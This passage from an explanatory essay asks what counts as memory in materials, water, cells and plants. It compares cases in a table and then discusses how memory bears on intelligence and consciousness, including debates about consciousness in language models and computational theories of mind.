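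The suspension meets nearly all the conditions. Shearing it at different amplitudes leaves the particles in different arrangements, and the arrangement stays the same between shears and determines the response to the next one. As with the bucket of sand, the experimenter supplies the cue, but the particles' own response depends on earlier shearing.

Baulin, Füchslin and colleagues (2025) would set a stricter condition. In *Material-Based Intelligence*, they distinguish passive memory, such as a scratch that only records an event, from active memory, a dynamically maintained state that shapes what the system does next. One of their examples is a bacterium that adjusts its sensitivity to a chemical by adding small tags to its receptors, according to how much of the chemical it has recently encountered. The requirement that the state shape what the system does next is close to the distinction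 between a record and a memory. But requiring dynamic maintenance would exclude both the suspension and a magnetic disk, and it would be strange to deny that a disk is memory because it needs no power to keep a file.

### A bucket of water

In 2003 Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka used a tank of water as part of a computer. Small motors made ripples on the surface, a camera filmed them, and the computer turned the picture into a list of numbers $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$. The only part they trained was a weighted sum,

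$$y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_n x_n + c,$$

whose sign gave the answer. This is reservoir computing, with a read-out too simple to do the task alone.

In one task the answer had to be "yes" when exactly one of two inputs, $a$ and $b$, was on. No weighted sum $w_1 a + w_2 b + c$ can do this by being positive for "yes" and negative for "no". It would need $w_1 + c > 0$ and $w_2 + c > 0$, and therefore $w_1 + w_2 + 2c > 0$. But it would also need $c < 0$ and $w_1 + w_2 + c < 0$, which together give $w_1 + w_2 + 2c < 0$. With the water in between, a weighted sum succeeded. Something between the motors and the sum must therefore have combined the inputs in a way that a weighted sum cannot, either the waves or the camera and image processing that turned them into numbers.

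That task doesn't require a memory, since both inputs are present at once. In another task, which comes closer to requiring one, the motors converted recordings of the spoken words "zero" and "one" into ripples, and the read-out had to tell the two words apart. The sound of a word changes from moment to moment, but near the end of the word the water's surface still carries ripples from its beginning. The water thus turns a sequence in time into a pattern in space that a weighted sum can use.

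The water keeps a trace of past disturbances only until it settles. If ripples die away with a response time of two seconds, less than 1 per cent of their height is left after ten seconds. Like the stone that is still warm after sunset, the water isn't a long-term memory, however we resolve the dispute about who does the reading.

Some researchers hold that reading the water's state from outside disqualifies it. The weights are in the computer, and without them nothing distinguishes a "zero" ripple from a "one" ripple. *Autonomous Physical Computation* would support this view, since it requires a material to have a physically organised read-out before it can compute. Baulin and colleagues also list physical reservoirs with a trained software read-out among the designs that a truly intelligent material would have to move beyond.

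Their opponents can point out that storage devices normally need separate equipment to read them. A disk needs a head that moves over it, and a memory chip needs circuits that amplify its tiny charges, yet we say that the disk and the chip store the data. The weighted sum also can't supply missing information, because if somebody calms the surface before the camera takes its picture, no choice of weights will recover the beginning of the word.

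Both sides describe the set-up correctly but draw the system's boundary in different places. The water, camera and computer together have a short-term memory, and the water is its store. Whether the water alone has a memory depends on its own responses. Small waves pass through each other almost unchanged, so a new push produces nearly the same ripples whether or not old ones are present. In a suspension, by contrast, past shearing changes which particles collide under the next shear. Both materials are read from outside, so outside reading is a poor reason to exclude either. A better reason to exclude the water is that its past hardly affects how it responds to something new.

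### The "water memory" of 1988

A much stronger claim about water dates from 1988, when the immunologist Jacques Benveniste and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* with an antibody that makes certain white blood cells release their contents. They diluted the antibody in water repeatedly, in some cases by a total factor of $10^{120}$, and reported that the water still affected the cells. Even if they had started with $6 \times 10^{23}$ molecules, the expected number left would have been about $6 \times 10^{-97}$. Newspapers concluded that the water remembered the antibody.

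This claim fits the pattern of the one-bit memory well, and its advocates specified both the event and the response. Adding the antibody and diluting it is the write, the time in the tube is the wait, and adding the cells is the read. But the experiment failed when *Nature* sent its editor John Maddox, the magician James Randi and the fraud investigator Walter Stewart to the laboratory to check it. The treated water had no more effect than plain water when the people who counted the cells didn't know which tubes had contained the antibody.

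If the response doesn't depend on the event, there is no trace to look for. Independent measurements also make a trace unlikely. The network of weak bonds between water molecules would be an obvious place to store one, but in 2005 Cowan and colleagues found that this network loses its structure within about 50 femtoseconds ($5 \times 10^{-14}$ seconds). The ripples in Fernando and Sojakka's tank last some $10^{13}$ times longer because they are movements of the whole surface rather than arrangements of individual molecules.

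### The cases compared

The table applies the working list of conditions to each case. "Failed" means a blinded test found no effect, and "in part" means some of the evidence is indirect or incomplete.

| System and event | Selective writing | Persistence | Dormancy | Dependence on the event | Read-out | Effect through the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paramecium, baited wire | disputed | disputed (12 hours claimed) | disputed | disputed | disputed | untested |
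| *Stentor*, repeated jolts | shown | shown (an hour or more) | shown | shown | shown | in part |
| Human kidney cells, spaced pulses | shown | shown (about a day) | untested | shown | untested | untested |
| Slime mould, salt | shown | shown (a month while dormant) | shown | shown | shown | shown |
| Slime mould, tube widths | shown | shown | untested | shown | in part | untested |
| Slime mould together with its trail | shown | shown | shown | shown | shown | shown |
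| Pea seedling, fan and light | disputed | disputed (a day claimed) | disputed | disputed | disputed | untested |
| Thale cress, winter cold | shown | shown (the rest of the plant's life) | shown | shown | shown | shown |
| Sheared suspension | shown | shown (until stronger shearing) | shown | shown | shown | in part |
| Water tank with camera and computer | shown | seconds only | no, the ripples keep moving | shown | shown | untested |
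| Water after extreme dilution | failed | failed | failed | failed | failed | failed |

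## What memory does and does not show about intelligence and consciousness

Thale cress, a salted slime mould and a sheared suspension meet most or all of the conditions on the working list. Those conditions concern storage and its later effects, not experience or the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. On this *neutral* view, a system can have a memory without being intelligent, or without being conscious (where being conscious means that there is something it is like to be that system).

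### Storage without recollection

Patients with amnesia provide some of the best evidence that memory doesn't require conscious recollection. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could hold a conversation but soon forgot it. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. Over three days he made fewer and fewer mistakes, although he never remembered having done the task. The practice had left a trace that affected his later attempts.

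Molaison's score on an intelligence test didn't fall after the operation, so a person can lose the ability to form new memories of events and still reason well. But he kept many of his older memories and could hold a few items in mind, so his case doesn't show that anyone could be intelligent with no memory. A disk, by contrast, can hold a library and return any page of it but can't solve a problem, even if we double its capacity.

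Molaison was conscious throughout, so he isn't an example of memory without consciousness. The disk is a better candidate, though a panpsychist, who thinks that all matter has some experience, would reject it. The neutral view holds only that storing files wouldn't make the disk conscious, which could be true even if the disk were conscious for some other reason.

### A dispute about a word?

Klein, who reserves "memory" for conscious recollection, would say Molaison's improvement wasn't memory. Other critics reserve the word for cognitive processes, and philosophers call whatever distinguishes these from other processes the *mark of the cognitive*. Lee's *What is cognitive about ‘plant cognition’?* discusses a popular candidate, computation over representations with *non-derived content*. A representation is a state that stands for something, and its content is non-derived if its meaning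 doesn't come from an interpreter. The word "fire" on an alarm has derived content because people gave it that meaning, whereas a mouse's inner state might be about a cage even if nobody interprets it. The philosopher Fred Adams concludes that the word "memory" must mean something different when applied to plants than when applied to people, because the underlying process is different.

Lee argues that this proposal should be taken seriously because it comes from a widely accepted approach to cognitive science and keeps cognition separate from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The neutral view of memory also keeps memory separate from behaviour, since it identifies memory with a stored state rather than the changed response. Enactivists, who understand cognition through an organism's activity in its environment, deny that cognition needs representations. Lee expects a stalemate because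 both sides have long held their positions.

We can find out how much of the dispute is about words by avoiding the word "memory". Klein and a botanist could agree that thale cress stores a trace of winter, and that there is no evidence it recollects winter. If they then have nothing left to disagree about, their dispute was verbal. But they might still disagree about whether storage works the same way in plants and people. Experiments can answer that question, and Adams's argument depends on the answer because he argues from a difference in process.

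The answer may vary from one feature to another, so Lee recommends comparing abilities and mechanisms one at a time. When an insect touches a trigger hair on a Venus flytrap, the plant stores an electrical charge for up to twenty seconds, and a second touch within that time can close the trap. Neurons also signal by a change in voltage across the cell membrane, so the mechanism is partly shared. The mallow *Lavatera cretica* turns during the night to face the coming sunrise, and keeps doing so for several days without the sun to follow. This looks more like long-term storage, but the behaviour alone doesn't show whether the mechanism resembles anything in an animal. These comparisons don't require deciding whether either plant is cognitive.

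### The honorific objection

Sceptics often accept that plants and single cells do interesting things but deny that these things are cognitive. Colaço (2023), in *Connecting Unconventional Cognition to Humans*, considers an extreme form of this view, the *Mere Honorific Conclusion*, that calling a system cognitive means only that it is worth investigating. He doubts that any defender of plant cognition would accept it, but it is tempting because defenders admit that the organisms they study differ greatly from people, and because they often rely on new definitions of cognition. A critic who already thinks such a definition is too broad will take the fact that a slime mould satisfies it as further evidence that it is too broad.

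The philosopher Carrie Figdor takes the much stronger position in *Pieces of Mind* (2018) that psychological terms apply literally to such organisms. As Colaço describes her examples, researchers point to similarities in what people and other organisms do, and to mathematical models that fit both. Figdor thinks these similarities may give us reason to reconsider what the terms mean even when we apply them to people.

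Colaço objects that similarity is not enough, because one model can represent very different things. The same exponential curve describes a cooling stone and a leaking capacitor, but heat is not a kind of electric charge. Figdor could reply that the heat and the charge both literally decay, since "decay" names the pattern and not the thing that follows it. The working list also uses "memory" to name a pattern, and on that usage Figdor is right about thale cress. If "memory" instead names a particular psychological process, a shared pattern doesn't establish that the process is present.

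Colaço sees two ways to avoid the Mere Honorific Conclusion. One is *unification*, the idea that a broad account of cognition should help explain human abilities that everyone already regards as cognitive. For example, some scientists think human memory depends on molecules inside neurons as well as on synapses. This is controversial, but if they are right, research on single cells could explain part of how people remember.

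The other is *generativity*, meaning that a broad account leads researchers to phenomena they wouldn't otherwise have looked for, in people as well as in unusual organisms. Pamela Lyon, who defends such accounts, defines memory as the capacity to keep information for any time greater than zero. This definition covers almost everything, so by itself it explains little about human memory. Colaço treats such definitions as hypotheses and would judge this one by what it helps researchers find. He mentions one early result, a possible mechanism for neurons to read out a trace stored in molecules. Neither way out has produced much yet, and he accepts that researchers should abandon or redirect the programme if it doesn't connect with human cognition.

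The claim that a system has a memory is easier to defend against the charge of being mere praise when it is neutral about whether the system is cognitive. Saying that thale cress has a memory of winter implies that interfering with the *FLC* gene will change when the plant flowers. That prediction could have been false, so the claim means more than that the plant is interesting, but it doesn't follow that the plant is cognitive.

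### Oil droplets that seem to seek and avoid

Some engineered oil droplets propel themselves, follow chemical gradients and avoid obstacles. Brancazio and Meyer, in *Minimal Model Explanations of Cognition*, note that someone who didn't know what the droplets were might think they were chasing food or escaping harm. The droplets are candidates for *minimal models*, which leave out most of a system's details but reproduce its large-scale behaviour.

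According to the philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice, a minimal model explains a behaviour only if the model and its target belong to the same *universality class*, a group of systems that behave alike because they share a few essential features. A grid of simple nodes can explain how fluids flow, for instance, because the grid itself has the essential features of flow. Patrick McGivern argues that, on this account, either droplets are themselves cognitive or they aren't good minimal models of cognition.

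Brancazio and Meyer reject the dilemma because they don't think cognitive behaviours form a universality class. They understand cognition by its biological function, which is to help an organism meet its needs, and they find that neither the droplets' organisation nor their behaviour shows cognition in this sense. Droplets can still be useful to researchers, because if a droplet can follow a gradient without any internal representation, then following a gradient doesn't prove that an organism has one.

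This reply depends on the functional definition, and someone who defined cognition by behaviour could accept that droplets have it. But the example shows why similar behaviour is weak evidence of memory. A bacterium that follows a gradient uses about 8,000 receptors and two feedback cycles that run at different speeds to compare chemical levels. To compare the present level with an earlier one, it must keep a trace of the earlier level. A droplet that moved because of a chemical difference between its two sides would need no such trace, although its movement might look the same to an observer.

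### Why absence can count for more than presence

Memory can be evidence about consciousness even if it isn't sufficient for it. To take invented numbers, suppose we think a certain system is as likely to be conscious as not. Suppose also that 99 per cent of conscious systems have a particular kind of memory, and so do 90 per cent of the unconscious systems we might confuse with them. If we find that the system has this memory, the probability that it is conscious rises only from 50 to about 52 per cent:

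$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.5}{0.99 \times 0.5 + 0.90 \times 0.5} \approx 0.52.$$

If we find that it lacks this memory, the probability falls to about 9 per cent. The more common the memory is among unconscious systems, the less its presence raises the probability that a system is conscious.

*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) proposes a requirement of this kind, *continual learning*, and argues that language models don't meet it because their weights normally stay fixed once they are in use. The paper leaves open whether a model could be conscious during training. It also treats continual learning as necessary but not sufficient. For example, a language model with a small added module that keeps learning wouldn't necessarily be conscious of its conversations.

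Whether Molaison is a counterexample to a theory that consciousness requires memory depends on the kind of memory the theory requires. He was conscious but could not form new long-term memories of events, so consciousness does not require those. His case doesn't rule out a requirement of continual learning, because he went on learning skills.

The same asymmetry applies to intelligence. A system that keeps no trace of one attempt can't use it to improve the next, so a complete lack of memory is a serious limitation. But we can infer little about a system's intelligence from a large memory, as the disk shows.

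In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) hold that consciousness and intelligence are separable in principle. But they find that the features theories associate with consciousness overlap closely with those general intelligence needs, so on some theories a more capable AI system may also be a better candidate for consciousness.

How much any such feature counts depends on the level of description at which consciousness is supposed to arise. Chandaria and colleagues distinguish five levels: behaviour, computation, causal structure, the organism, and the organism together with its environment. In their illustrative assessments of current language models, the probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8. They stress that this spread shows how sensitive the result is to assumptions and isn't an established range. The result depended as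 much on how they divided their confidence among the levels as on how they read the evidence. The weight given to evidence of memory would presumably depend just as much on these assumptions.

### When a description may be relative

We can accept that a claim about memory is relative to a description, as it is for the slime mould and its trail. Many people think consciousness is different, because whether an animal is in pain surely can't depend on where a biologist draws a boundary or which voltage an engineer calls 1.

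The view that running the right computation is enough for consciousness faces a further problem about what counts as implementing a computation. Suppose a latch goes through write-1, wait and read. The wire $R$ stays low throughout, so cutting it beforehand and fixing that input low would not have changed any voltage in the run. But the altered device could no longer store a 0, so it would not be a one-bit memory. This is not an objection to the account of memory, because that account is meant to cover inputs the device could have received as well as those it did.

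Now suppose that a much larger device has experiences because of the computation it implements. Cutting a wire that would have stayed idle could then end an experience without changing any of the device's activity. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, describe the general objection that computation depends on what could have happened, whereas consciousness presumably depends only on what does happen. Anaesthetics, for instance, presumably work by blocking activity that would otherwise have occurred, not by removing possibilities that would have stayed unused.

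Not everyone shares this intuition. Campero and colleagues point out that integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a certain kind of causal structure, counts inactive elements too. A neuron that stays silent when it could have fired can also carry information. But someone who accepts the intuition can't solve the problem of the rock the way we did for memory, by appealing to counterfactuals.

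In the "Dancing with Pixies" argument, Bishop uses the rock against computational theories of consciousness. If following the right sequence of computational states under some mapping were enough for experience, Putnam's proof would imply that rocks and clouds have experiences like ours. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, conclude that computation isn't what makes a system conscious. Someone who requires a computation to support counterfactuals can deny that the rock runs it, but then has to explain why a wire that carries no signal matters to experience.

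### Is any computation independent of observers?

Alexander Lerchner argues in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) that computation always depends on a mapmaker, an experiencing agent who divides continuous physical processes into a finite set of meaningful states. One could read the same series of voltages as Beethoven's Fifth Symphony or as stock prices. If computation requires an experiencing agent to interpret it, it can't produce experience in the first place.

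Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, accept this point about labels but not the general conclusion. No experiment could show that it is wrong to label a high voltage 0. An investigator's choice of variables and boundaries, by contrast, can be wrong, because it leads to predictions about interventions that may fail. They propose that if consciousness is computational at all, the relevant property must meet two conditions:

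- it stays the same when we rename the system's variables without changing how they behave, and
- it depends on an organisation in which the variables constrain one another, and which shows in how the system responds to interventions.

These conditions are meant to be necessary, not sufficient. Ma and Kanai illustrate this with a *Hopfield network*, a set of connected units that stores patterns. If we start the network near a stored pattern, it settles into that pattern. It recovers from a small disturbance, but a larger one can move it to a different pattern. The network meets both conditions, but Ma and Kanai don't find it a plausible candidate for consciousness, because it has no model of itself and lacks other features that theories of consciousness require. The latch seems to meet both conditions too, since each gate holds the other in place. A system can therefore have a memory that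 doesn't depend on labels and still provide almost no evidence of experience.

An investigator also has to decide how finely to describe the system. Ma and Kanai argue that once the boundary, the variables and the possible interventions are fixed, the system's own behaviour can determine the right level of detail. One measure they mention is *effective information*, roughly how much the next state reveals about which state we set. Suppose a store has four voltage levels. From any of the three lowest, it moves at random to one of those three, but it stays at the highest if we put it there. If we set all four levels equally often, the effective information is

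$$2 - \tfrac{3}{4}\log_2 3 \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}.$$

If we group the three lowest levels as "low" and set "low" and "high" equally often, the measure is exactly 1 bit. It is therefore higher for the coarser description, in which the store holds one bit.

But the two calculations set the highest level with different frequencies, a quarter of the time in the first and half the time in the second. If we set it a quarter of the time in both, the coarser description also scores 0.81 bits. The preference for the coarser description therefore comes from the convention of setting every state in a description equally often. For memory this hardly matters, because both descriptions are true of the store. But if experience existed only at the level of description with the highest score, the convention would need a justification. Ma and Kanai admit that the choice of measure depends partly on theory,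 and they would settle it by comparing the predictions of different theories of consciousness.

Bishop and Nasuto think describing real mechanisms limits the mapmaker's choices but doesn't eliminate them. They rely partly on the fact that the gate computes AND or OR depending on its labels, but this doesn't affect whether the latch stores a bit. They also argue that natural selection can favour a mechanism for what it does without fixing which computation it performs, because somebody still has to decide what counts as a state, an input and an output.

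Bishop and Nasuto argue that metabolism is the basis of consciousness. A living cell continually produces the parts that keep it going, so what happens to it matters to its own survival. A disk's survival doesn't depend on the files it stores. They cite a robot that Nasuto and colleagues controlled with living rat neurons grown on an array of electrodes. The neurons received signals from the robot's surroundings and sent back commands, but the system showed no sign of independent agency. Bishop and Nasuto attribute this to the absence of a whole organism's metabolism. But the cultured neurons also lacked the organisation of a rat's brain, so we can't tell from the experiment which absence mattered.

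Bishop and Nasuto allow that an artificial system could be conscious if it had the right physical organisation. To decide whether a system has that organisation, somebody must still choose where the organism ends and which reactions belong to its metabolism. They regard metabolic organisation as a physical property that we can investigate, and such choices don't make it imaginary. So the need for similar choices isn't enough to show that a computer's causal organisation exists only for an observer.
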